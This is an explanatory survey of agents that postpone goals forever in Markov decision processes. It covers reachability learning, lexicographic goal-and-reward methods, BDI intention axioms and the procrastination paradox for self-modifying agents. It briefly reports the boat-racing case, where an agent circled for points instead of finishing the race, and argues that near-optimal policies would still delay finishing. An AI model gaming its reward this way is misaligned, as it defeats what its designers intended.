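In the button machine, "press" gives W distance 1, and "wait" doesn't affect this distance because it only leads back to W. In the corridor, the agent always walks forward. Removing the inferior actions first matters because the agent could otherwise choose a short, risky route over a longer one that is more likely to succeed.

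Palasamudram and colleagues use a version of this rule inside end components. They find the states with a best action that leads out of the component, treat those states as temporary targets, and steer the agent towards them from the component's other states. This requires the agent to know which transitions are possible, whereas an agent that mixes needs only the values.

All states of an end component have the same value, so they can be collapsed into one state that keeps only the actions that lead out. Palasamudram and colleagues instead keep the actions that stay inside as loops, but fix their value at 0, or at 1 if the component contains a target. Collapsing W removes "wait", so there is no tie, and the equation for the 0.8 machine becomes V(W) = 0.8, which has a single solution.

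A policy for the collapsed machine must be extended before it can be used in the original one. If the component had several states, the agent still has to reach the right exit, which requires one of the two previous methods. A learner must also decide from samples whether a component has a hidden exit. If any exit would have probability at least 0.01, the learner must try an action 459 times to bring the chance of missing the exit below 1%, and it usually doesn't know the minimum exit probability.

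Value iteration from 0 gives a lower bound on the true value, and value iteration from 1 gives an upper bound. Interval iteration, also known as bounded value iteration, runs both and stops when the bounds are close enough. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ as common tolerances.

The second bound matters even without end components. In state s2, the agent leaves for the target with probability ε at each step. If ε is one in a million, an estimate that starts at 0 rises by at most a millionth per round. A program that stops once the change falls below a millionth would report about 0.000002, although the true value is 1. With both bounds, the gap between them would still be nearly 1, so the program would continue.

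In the 0.8 machine, the lower bound is 0.8 and the upper bound stays at 1, so the program never stops, which at least makes the failure visible. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) explains that the bounds need not meet on arbitrary MDPs but do meet after suitable treatment of the end components. In practice, bounding therefore goes together with collapsing those components, and the collapsing removes the option of waiting.

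A good policy can also appear well before the bounds are tight. On a benchmark based on the dining philosophers problem, Palasamudram and colleagues found that their learner's policy had settled by the second stage of training, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

### Ruling out endless postponement by assumption

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, instead restrict the environment. They assume that no end component contains a non-terminal state, where a terminal state is either a target or a dead end that the agent never leaves. Every policy then reaches a terminal state with probability 1, so the agent cannot postpone the outcome forever. The button machine violates this assumption because of the loop at W.

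Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount. It fixes the estimates at 1 for targets and 0 for other terminal states, starts the rest at 0, and updates them from sampled steps. The hard part is proving that the estimates converge, because the usual proof for Q-learning relies on a discount factor γ < 1, which shrinks the largest error by at least that factor in each exact update. That proof fails when γ = 1.

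Chang and Bansal replace the discount with a property of the environment. Let Tₛ be the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy. They divide the error at each state by Tₛ and track the largest result. Any action uses up one step, so the average of Tₛ′ over the next states s′ is at most Tₛ − 1. It follows that each exact update multiplies the weighted error by at most

β = 1 − 1/(the largest Tₛ).

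Suppose each wait in the 0.8 machine breaks the button with probability 0.01. The slowest policy is to wait until the button breaks, which takes 100 steps on average, so β = 0.99. Waiting now has value 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, less than the 0.8 for pressing. Value iteration from 1 reaches 0.8 after 23 rounds. If the risk is one in a million, β is 0.999999 and the same calculation takes about 223,000 rounds. At zero risk, the longest expected time is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

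Under the assumption, Chang and Bansal prove that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. They also prove that a policy that picks any action with the highest estimate is eventually exactly optimal, however it breaks ties. They say the second result needs the assumption because with an end component such a policy "may cycle forever". Even under the assumption, the agent may take longer than necessary. If one route reaches the target in one step and another in k + 1 steps, both with certainty, the algorithm may choose either.

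The experiments compare two versions of Quasar with the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, which builds a model of the environment. The basic version updates its estimates after every step. The backward version waits until the end of an episode and then updates from the last step to the first. Each algorithm had 36 hours on each of nine standard benchmarks. These are the median numbers of samples after which the error stayed below 0.01, for five of the nine:

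| Benchmark | True value | Backward Quasar | Basic Quasar | Palasamudram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | never | never |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | never |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | never | never |

The order of updates makes a large difference. In firewire, the target is at least 76 steps from the start. The basic version still had an error of 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every episode reached the target, because each episode propagates information about a success back by only one state. The backward version propagates it to the start in one pass.

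These results are weaker evidence about choosing actions than they seem. On six of the nine benchmarks the true value is 1, and Chang and Bansal explain the backward version's speed there with a theorem for environments in which every reachable terminal state is a target. In such environments, every policy succeeds with probability 1 once endless postponement is excluded, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect its probability of success.

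The other three benchmarks, pacman, csma and zeroconf, did contain end components that violated the assumption, and Chang and Bansal collapsed these before learning began. The zeroconf result is uninformative because the true value and the final error were both about 0.00002, so an estimate of 0 would have given the same error. The pacman and csma results are informative, but in both benchmarks collapsing the end components had already removed the option of postponing forever. Chang and Bansal call learning in arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step.

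## When a second objective makes waiting pay

In the button machine, the agent gained nothing by waiting, so a rule for breaking ties was enough to make it press. Many agents also collect rewards while they pursue a goal. If waiting yields more reward than acting, each further wait is strictly better, so the tie-breaking rule never applies.

### A task with no best policy

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. At every step, an agent writes either a, which earns a reward of 1, or b, which earns nothing. A reward that arrives i steps from now is multiplied by λⁱ, where the discount factor λ is below 1. The agent must also write b infinitely often (GF b). This goal takes priority, so the agent maximizes expected discounted reward only among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying it, which here is 1.

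An agent that writes a forever earns 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), or 10 if λ = 0.9. That is the most any policy can earn, but it violates the goal. Any policy that meets the goal has to write b at some point, which costs it something, so it earns less than 10. It can still come as close to 10 as the designer likes. If the agent writes a for n steps and only b's after that, it earns 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ):

| Steps before the b's begin | Discounted reward |
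|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 |
| 50 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 9.9997 |

The least upper bound for permitted policies is therefore 10, and no permitted policy reaches it, even with memory and randomness. Hahn and colleagues state as a lemma that an optimal policy may not exist.

Suppose the agent writes one extra a before following a permitted policy with expected reward R. The new policy still meets the goal GF b, because that goal is absolutely live. Its expected reward is 1 + 0.9R, which closes a tenth of the gap between R and 10. Every permitted policy is therefore worse than the same policy started one step later.

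Suppose an agent has written a for 999 steps. At step 1,000, it can begin its b's, or write one more a and begin them at the next step. The extra a is worth less than 10⁻⁴⁵ viewed from the start of the run, but it is worth 1 at step 1,000, when the agent decides, just as it was at step 1. If the agent takes the better option every time, it earns the full 10 and never writes b.

Safety goals do not cause this trouble. If an agent only has to avoid certain states, a designer can delete every action that risks entering them and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the remaining actions. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) point out in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* that this separation does not work for omega-regular goals in general. In the a/b example, there is nothing to delete because both letters are harmless at every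 step.

### The same task with long-run average reward

Now suppose the agent maximizes its average reward per step over the whole infinite run, known as the mean payoff. An optimal policy then exists. For example, the agent can write b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a at all other steps. After a thousand steps it has written ten b's, for an average of 0.99. After a million steps it has written twenty, for an average of 0.99998. The average tends to the maximum of 1, and b occurs infinitely often.

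Under discounting, a b at step n always lowers the total by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. But no finite number of b's lowers a long-run average, and even infinitely many don't if they become rare enough. To keep the average optimal, the waits between b's have to grow without limit. After writing b at step 2ⁿ, the agent waits another 2ⁿ steps before the next one.

An agent with finite memory cannot do this. Suppose it chooses deterministically and has m memory states. If it writes a for m steps in a row, it has returned to an earlier memory state without writing b, so it will repeat that loop forever. To meet the goal, it must write b at least once in every m steps, so its average is at most 1 − 1/m. Kazemi and colleagues also apply the argument to randomized policies. Any finite-memory policy that meets the goal with probability 1 writes b with some positive long-run frequency f, so it earns at most 1 − f.

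Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the goal as well as on how rewards are added up. For the a/b agent, the cases work out as follows:

| Goal | Discounted reward, λ = 0.9 | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|
| F b | bound of 10, never reached | 1, by writing b once and then a forever |
| GF b | bound of 10, never reached | 1, but only with infinite memory |
| FG b | bound of 10, never reached | 0, by always writing b |
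| G b | 0, by always writing b | 0, by always writing b |

With the goal FG b (eventually always b), postponing the final, endless run of b's raises the discounted reward but leaves the average reward at 0, because the average depends only on that run.

The pattern for Büchi goals holds far beyond this example. In *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2005), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński study games in which two players move a token around a finite graph forever. Each vertex has a reward and a whole number called its priority. Player 1 receives the long-run average of the rewards if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and an infinite penalty otherwise. This parity condition can express every omega-regular goal, and a Büchi goal needs only the priorities 0 and 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that optimal strategies always exist, but that player 1 may need infinite memory,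 even for Büchi goals. For goals of the form FG X, player 1 needs no memory. Player 2 needs no memory in any of these games, according to *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011).

In the paper's example, player 1 makes all the moves and can choose between a loop that averages 10 but never passes the goal vertex and one that passes it but averages 6. Without memory or randomness, player 1 gets either the infinite penalty or 6. Taking the first loop k times before each visit to the goal gives an average of 10 − 4/(k + 1), and increasing k by one after every visit gives exactly 10. The paper also gives an upper bound for strategies with k memory states, printed as 10 + 8/(3k). The plus sign is a mistake, since the bound is derived from ((3k − 1)·10 + 2)/3k, which equals 10 − 8/(3k). The argument works with the corrected sign.

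Adding finite memory does not make optimality achievable either. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves that if player 1 has an optimal strategy with finite memory, player 1 also has one with no memory.

These demands arise when the agent must achieve the exact optimum. In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) show that if an agent in an MDP must satisfy a parity goal and keep its average reward strictly above 0, it has an optimal policy that is memoryless and randomized. If the average only has to be at least 0, optimal policies can require infinite memory, because a penalty of −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on still averages out to zero. Similarly, an a/b agent that must average more than 0.99 can write b with probability 0.005 at every step, which gives an average of 0.995 and requires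 no memory.

### Settling for nearly the best

When no policy is optimal, a designer can choose a tolerance ε and accept any permitted policy whose reward is within ε of the least upper bound. For discounted rewards in a known environment, Hahn and colleagues construct such a policy in three steps:

1. Compute the highest satisfaction probability from each state and delete every action that lowers it.
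2. Using the remaining actions, find the policy with the highest discounted reward and ignore the goal.
3. Follow that policy for a while, then switch permanently to one that achieves the goal with the highest probability.

The deletion makes the policy thrifty, so the agent never throws away any chance of success, and the switch makes it equalizing, so that chance doesn't stay pending forever. In the a/b example, the first step deletes nothing and the second produces "always write a", so success depends entirely on the switch.

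The agent can switch at a fixed time. To come within 0.01 of the bound with λ = 0.9, it needs to write a for 66 steps, and each tenfold cut in the tolerance adds about 22 more. With λ = 0.99, the bound is 100, and coming within 0.01 of it takes 917 steps. These switching times depend on the discount factor and the tolerance, not on the goal GF b.

Alternatively, the agent can switch with a small probability at each step. It then has to remember only whether it has switched, and it will switch eventually with probability 1. But on average it delays the switch much longer for the same reward. If the a/b agent switches with probability 0.001 before each letter, it earns about 9.90 and takes a thousand steps on average to switch. A fixed switch after 44 steps earns the same. A random switch sometimes happens in the first few steps, when rewards are worth most, so the designer has to make the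 probability of switching at each step very small.

If an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward switched permanently, its average would fall to 0, so it has to alternate. In one environment that Kazemi and colleagues describe, the agent must travel between a rewarding state and a goal state. If it collects k rewards between visits to the goal, its average is k/(k + 2), so collecting 198 rewards per visit brings the average within 0.01 of the maximum.

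Křetínský and colleagues use alternation when the agent does not know the probabilities in advance. In their example, one action secures the goal and another may give more reward. The agent tries each action many times to estimate its average reward. If the other action looks better, the agent repeats it K times, takes the goal action once, and then repeats this cycle. It meets the goal with probability 1, even if its estimates are wrong, and with high probability its average reward is close to the best possible. An agent that never stops refining its estimates can reach the exact optimum in this example, but only with infinite memory.

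### Letting chance end the rewarding phase

The three-step method requires a model of the environment. For agents that must learn by trial and error, Hahn and colleagues combine the reward and the goal in an omega-regular reward machine, a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. They then convert the product of this machine and the environment into a new MDP with two phases and only one kind of reward.

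In phase one, the agent collects its ordinary rewards without any discount. After each step, the process moves to phase two with probability 1 − λ. The chance of still being in phase one after i steps is λⁱ, so the expected total equals the discounted reward in the original problem. (The formal definition has λ and 1 − λ interchanged, but the accompanying explanation has them the right way round.)

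In phase two, ordinary rewards stop. Each accepting transition has probability 1 − ζ of ending the run and giving the agent a bonus f. Otherwise the run continues. This part reuses an earlier reduction for Büchi goals alone. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions receives f with probability 1.

The switch to phase two is random and may come after any step, so in phase one the agent has to stay in a position from which it can succeed. It no longer chooses when to turn to the goal. For the a/b agent with λ = 0.9, the best policy writes a in phase one and b in phase two, which earns 10 + f. The converted problem therefore has an optimal policy, unlike the original.

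That policy still needs a switching time before the agent can use it in the original problem. If the agent copied the random switch, with probability 0.1 after each step, the switch and the discount would both reduce its rewards, leaving it with only about 5.26. Hahn and colleagues instead have it follow the phase-one policy for k steps, with k large enough that later rewards hardly matter, and then follow the phase-two policy. The designer can choose k after training by deciding how much lost reward to tolerate.

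The bonus f has to be large enough that the agent never gives up any chance of success for more reward. Suppose policies can differ by up to 10 in reward, and the best policy that falls short of the highest possible chance of success does so by 0.01. Then f must exceed roughly 10/0.01 = 1,000. In an unknown environment, the designer doesn't know either number beforehand and has to guess.

Hahn and colleagues tested the method using Q-learning, with λ = 0.99 throughout, on nine problems that had between 6 and 1,254 states in the product. Training took under three minutes on every problem and under a second on the quickest. The problems were small enough to use lookup tables and to check the learned policies' values against exact calculations. In one problem, a robot patrols the four corners of an office, and a dangling wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can try to fix the wire, with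 a 1 in 5 risk of being disabled, or take the long way round forever. A reward for each completed round can favour the repair, because the shorter route brings rewards sooner. With the endless patrol as the primary goal, the robot learned to avoid the wire. Hahn and colleagues report training times and settings but not how long the final policies put off their goals.

Kazemi and colleagues adapt the idea to average rewards, where a single move to phase two would not be enough. Each rewarding step raises a flag with probability β. While the flag is up, every step gives less reward than any step with the flag down, and only an accepting transition or a penalized reset lowers the flag. With β = 0.01, the a/b agent would write about a hundred a's for every b and get an average reward of about 0.99. They prove that if β is small enough and the penalties are large enough, the learned policy achieves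 the goal with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen tolerance of the best average reward.

### What ranking the goal first protects

All these methods use a lexicographic ordering, which ranks the goal strictly above the reward. This prevents one serious failure, trading away the chance of success for more reward. For the patrol robot, no number of quick rounds can make up for a 1 in 5 risk of never patrolling again.

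Ranking the goal strictly above the reward doesn't determine when the agent acts. All the permitted a/b policies satisfy the goal with probability 1, so they differ only in reward, and a later start always yields more of it. Replacing the strict ranking with a bonus for success, however large, doesn't change this, because every permitted policy receives the same bonus. If the second objective penalized elapsed time instead, earlier action would score higher.

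This weakens one of the applications Hahn and colleagues suggest. In a well-known case of a reward function gone wrong, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, and the designers had assumed it would also finish the race. Hahn and colleagues propose making "eventually finish" the primary goal and leaving the points as the reward, so that an agent that never finishes would fail. But if circling for targets earns more points than racing, the near-optimal policies circle until further points are almost worthless and only then head for the finish, whereas the designers presumably wanted the agent to race.

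Adding a second objective does not by itself give an agent a reason to wait. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study an agent that must maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often while keeping the probability of visiting another set infinitely often above a threshold. For instance, a robot might service several locations and have to keep returning to its charger. They prove that whenever some policy meets the threshold, an optimal one exists, and that it can be a single random choice, made at the start, between two memoryless policies that may themselves be randomized. Neither objective depends on when the visits happen, so the agent gains nothing by postponing them.

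Hahn and colleagues also suggest using their machines to model Ulysses contracts, in which an agent restricts its own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The goal is the contract, and the rewards are the temptations. However, a contract of the form GF b only forbids giving in forever, so the agent can still give in at any particular step.

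## Intentions, promises and trust in one's later self

An agent that postpones a goal relies on its later self to achieve it. People who study intention treat this reliance as normal, since an intention is useful partly because it lasts from planning to acting. They have to explain how long an intention should last and what guarantees that the agent acts before the intention ends. Researchers on self-modifying AI face another form of the problem, because an agent that can rewrite itself needs grounds for trusting the version that will act in its place.

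### Intentions that have to end

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analyse commitment by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise the strongest form of this commitment, in which the agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. A weaker form also lets the agent drop the goal under other stated conditions.

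Persistence of this kind does not prevent endless postponement. In the button machine, an agent that knows the button works and is still unpressed has no reason to drop the goal, so it can keep the goal and wait forever. Cohen and Levesque also assume that agents do not defer such goals forever, and Rao and Georgeff adopt a similar axiom.

Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a tree whose branches include the agent's choices. A formula about paths is "inevitable" if it holds on every path from the present point and "optional" if it holds on at least one. With INTEND for what the agent intends, and F for "eventually" as before, their axiom of "no infinite deferral" is:

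INTEND(φ) → inevitable F ¬INTEND(φ)

They introduce it as a ban on procrastination, but the formula only requires the agent to drop the intention at some point. An agent satisfies the axiom if it intends to press the button, waits ten steps, then gives up and never presses it. So does an agent that forms the intention every Monday and abandons it every Tuesday, forever.

The axiom has the same "eventually" form as the request-and-grant goal, so no finite record of the agent's intentions could prove a violation.

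In other cases the axiom is too strong. It would require a robot that intends to patrol forever to abandon that intention eventually. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem for maintenance goals and suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act.

### From the intention to the deed

For the deed to follow, the agent must not be free to give up early. Rao and Georgeff define three kinds of commitment to an intention that φ will inevitably happen at some point. For each, they prove that the agent will come to believe φ if it also satisfies the no-deferral axiom and the condition in the last column:

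| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ | none |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | it goes on believing φ is possible until it believes φ |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | it keeps φ as a goal until it believes φ |

"Until" is weaker here than the U of LTL, because it also allows the agent to keep the intention forever. A blindly committed agent therefore either comes to believe φ or intends it forever, and the no-deferral axiom rules out the second case. The axiom would not be enough without blind commitment, because it allows the agent to drop the intention before believing φ.

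So far the agent only comes to believe that φ has happened. To prove that φ does happen, Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL(φ) → φ. They concede that real agents would struggle to satisfy it in full, because it covers beliefs about whether their intentions will succeed. The result only requires the agent's beliefs about the present to be true.

In the button machine, these axioms can hold only if the tree does not contain the path on which the agent waits forever. A blindly committed agent must drop its intention at some step, but it may do so only once it correctly believes "done", and "done" never holds on that path. The axioms therefore describe an agent that has already excluded endless waiting, but not how it did so.

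Rao and Georgeff are dissatisfied with these theorems. The proofs never use their axiom that an agent performs any basic action it intends, so the theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. The further conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents are outside the agent's control. Their last theorem therefore concerns a single-minded agent that carries out an intended basic action at every step and keeps its beliefs about φ as it does so.

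This comes closer to explaining success, but an agent can satisfy both conditions by intending "wait" at every step and always believing that it can still press later. Only the axiom against deferral rules out that agent.

The same theorem is meant to avoid the "Little Nell" problem, which Drew McDermott described in 1982. A rescuer intends to save Nell from an approaching train, concludes from this that she will be saved, and drops the intention because she no longer seems to need help. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes only the conditional claim that it will succeed if it keeps acting on its intentions, so once it drops the intention, it has no reason to expect success.

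### Promises and goals with a date

A promise with no deadline raises the same difficulty between two parties. If a promise is broken at the first step when the promiser can no longer keep it, someone who promises to press a reliable button at some time never breaks the promise by waiting. The same result follows in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, if a breach is defined as an event that happens at some step.

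A time limit is also useful inside an agent's program. Many agent programmers have adopted single-minded commitment, under which the agent may drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. An agent with a reliable button never comes to believe that "press at some time" is impossible, but after ten waits it knows that it has failed to "press within ten steps". If the programmer has the agent discard failed goals, the agent satisfies the no-deferral axiom without a separate rule. The limit still does not make the agent press, but it lets the agent respond to the failure.

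### The procrastination paradox

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* points out that such an agent cannot rule out a bad decision by working out in advance everything its successor will do, unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent. The agent therefore has to trust its successor's reasoning in general. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 report, shows how this trust can go wrong.

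Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the paradox for an agent that departs from its default action only if it has a formal proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high. In the button case, the default is to press, which is worth 1. The alternative is to wait, which leaves the agent with the same program in the same situation one step later, so waiting is worth whatever the next decision is worth.

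The agent can then reason as follows:

1. At the next step, I will either press by default or have a proof that what I do instead is worth at least as much as pressing. I know this from my own program.
2. If I press, the outcome is worth 1.
3. If I have such a proof, its conclusion is true, because I trust proofs in my own system. The outcome is then worth at least 1.
4. In both cases, waiting now is worth at least as much as pressing now.

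That conclusion is the proof the agent needs to wait, so it waits. At the next step it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

The error is in step 3. Let T be the formal theory in which the agent constructs its proofs. Step 3 assumes that T contains a principle of self-trust: for every statement φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. A theory that contains this principle therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

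Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true". If we add ¬φ to T, the enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in T, which amounts to proving that adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

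Breaking ties in favour of pressing would stop the agent from using the argument above. But it would not make the agent reliable, because an inconsistent theory also contains a proof that waiting is strictly better.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem can also arise without formal proofs, because the informal reasoning requires only that the agent trust its successor enough. Researchers have found versions of the paradox in two attempts to weaken that trust. To avoid it, the agent needs a sound theory, meaning one that proves only true statements. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can prove "the button is pressed at some step" and also prove, for each particular step, that the button is not pressed then. No finite calculation can derive a contradiction from these statements, just as no finite record can refute F done.

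An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory, ZFC, avoids the paradox. It cannot justify step 3, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. However, for the same reason it cannot approve plainly harmless changes to itself, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Even doing nothing counts as a change to itself in this framework, because a later version of the agent makes the next decision.

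### Trust that runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a simple repair in which trust weakens along the chain. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then justify a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅, and so on. By this argument, a chain that starts with T₇ can wait at most seven times in the button case, because the agent that uses T₀ has no principle of trust to rely on and therefore presses the button.

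The subscript counts down with each rewrite, which provides the decreasing quantity that proofs of liveness usually need. It also limits useful changes, because after seven rewrites the agent can't justify an eighth in this way, however beneficial. The designer could instead start with a theory that trusts every Tₙ and let the agent choose n when it makes its first successor. The chain of successors would then have no limit fixed in advance, but it would still be finite.

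Fallenstein and Soares prefer a result of Fallenstein's that allows indefinitely many rewrites. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves a principle of trust in the next. The principle covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ) holds", where a computer can check each case. This includes the claim that, for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world before time ℓ, but not the claim that the button is pressed at some time. The agent can therefore rely on its successors' proofs about safety, but has no comparable justification for relying on their proofs that something will eventually happen.

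To apply this result to utility, Fallenstein and Soares discount later rewards. Comparing two actions then becomes a list of finite checks. Each check adds what the proposed action earns up to some time to the most it could still earn afterwards, and compares the total with what the default earns up to some other time. If the proposed action passes every check, it is at least as good as the default.

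Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the press onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it waits at the first step, it earns at most 9 in total. If it presses at once, it earns about 9.02 in the first 22 steps alone. A finite check can therefore refute the claim that waiting is just as good, whereas no such check exists for the undiscounted goal F done. But discounting changes the goal, because the agent now also cares when it presses.

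*Vingean Reflection*, a report on open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares further repairs. "Marcello's Waterfall" allows an unlimited chain of trust but is subject to the paradox, since each agent is willing to leave the goal to the next. The "Consistency Waterfall" and "model polymorphism" avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle. Waterfall agents still have to modify themselves at every step, because they cannot trust exact copies. An agent built on model polymorphism can trust an exact copy, but only about future decisions, not its current one.

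This restriction has practical drawbacks. Suppose an agent faces a difficult decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action after proving it safe. Copying the choice would save work, but none of these designs allows it. Agents built on most of these designs also could not rely on their own notes. If such an agent proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

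One commenter on the report thinks agents should not always be able to copy in this way. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true whatever the action is, even though nobody has checked whether the action is safe. The report accepts the point and requires that a chain of imitation begin with a copy that did the checking itself. Similarly, some agent has to press the button without relying on a later one to do it.

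### Probabilities instead of proofs

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not necessarily avoid the trouble. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains that Christiano showed such an assignment can be accurate about itself. But Fallenstein and Soares report Fallenstein's finding that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

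*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version of the failure. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each step has one agent, which wants the button pressed at that step or later. Let bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press it if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1 and may do anything otherwise.

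Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Any press that counts towards bᵢ₊₁ also counts towards bᵢ, so bᵢ₊₁ is at most bᵢ and is also below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1, and no agent is ever required to press. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to an eventual press although nobody ever presses.

The model defines "agent i or a later agent presses" by the same kind of equivalence that failed to define F done, so the statement can be true at every step even if nobody ever presses. A commenter on the post similarly points out that the original argument's chain of reasoning has no base case.

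One proposed repair is to make utility a continuous function of the agents' actions, for example by discounting, so that sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect. A reply to the post questions whether this fits everything people value. Under such a utility function, a good civilisation that ended after enough steps would be almost as good as one that survived indefinitely, and many people would reject that.

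A comment on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* suggests weakening what the agent can establish about itself, by preventing the system from proving that the probability of an eventual press is above a certain level. This might block the paradox, but it gives up some of the self-knowledge that made the system attractive. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Avoiding that obstacle does not by itself make an agent act promptly, because waiting and pressing still have the same undiscounted probability of success.

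Some readers doubt that the paradox matters, because no real machine runs forever and many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. If the agents know which of them is last, that agent has no successor to rely on and will press the button, so the circular argument for waiting fails. This objection is weaker when nobody knows which step is last, because a machine might then be switched off after waiting a thousand times, each time on the basis of the same faulty proof. Still, the derivation depends on a very strong kind of self-trust, and none of this work shows that a deployed system reasons this way.

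The endlessly waiting agent violates few of Rao and Georgeff's axioms. It never abandons its goal, and it correctly believes at every step that the button has not yet been pressed. It does violate the axiom against infinite deferral, since it holds its intention forever, but that does not tell a designer what to change. The derivation is more useful to a designer because it shows that the failure comes from the agent's trust in its own future proofs. Simply adding "I will not postpone this forever" to the agent's beliefs could make matters worse, because the agent could then cite that belief as a reason to wait.

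## Turning a repeated goal into discounted reward

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize reward, so a designer who wants an agent to learn a temporal-logic goal must translate the goal into rewards. On the product MDP, every omega-regular goal becomes a Büchi goal, so the designer can reward accepting transitions and ignore the rest of the formula.

The designer still has to decide how to treat the steps in between. The goal includes no penalty for them, but learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, so each step of delay lowers the total. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several ways to translate the goal into rewards, which differ in how much they penalize delay. Those with no penalty match the goal more closely, but they again give pressing the button and waiting the same value.

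### Rewarding every accepting visit

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt in 2014, according to Hahn and colleagues (2018). They used a Rabin automaton, an older deterministic type with pairs of transition sets (B, G). It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, transitions in G occur infinitely often and transitions in B only finitely often. The designer picks a pair, and the agent loses R₋ for each transition in B and gains R₊ for each transition in G. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, maximizing this reward will find one, given the right pair, a large enough ratio R₋/R₊ and a discount factor close enough to 1.

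Hahn and colleagues refute the claim with two small examples. In the first, an agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and must eventually settle in one of the two neighbouring corners without ever entering the opposite one. "Go" moves it along the row with probability p and along the column otherwise, and "rest" keeps it in place. The agent can succeed with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands. But each Rabin pair rewards resting in only one of the two neighbouring corners. An agent that lands in the other goes again and risks entering the forbidden corner, so with p = 1/2 it succeeds with probability only 2/3. Büchi automata avoid this problem because they have no pairs to choose between.

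The second example, "riskReward", applies to Büchi automata too. A robot must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter the blue one. One opening action guarantees success. The other leads with probability p to a cell where the robot can collect rewards more often, but it may also lead to failure. If p is above 1/2, the policy with the highest average reward chooses the risky action, and so does the policy with the highest discounted reward when the discount factor is close to 1.

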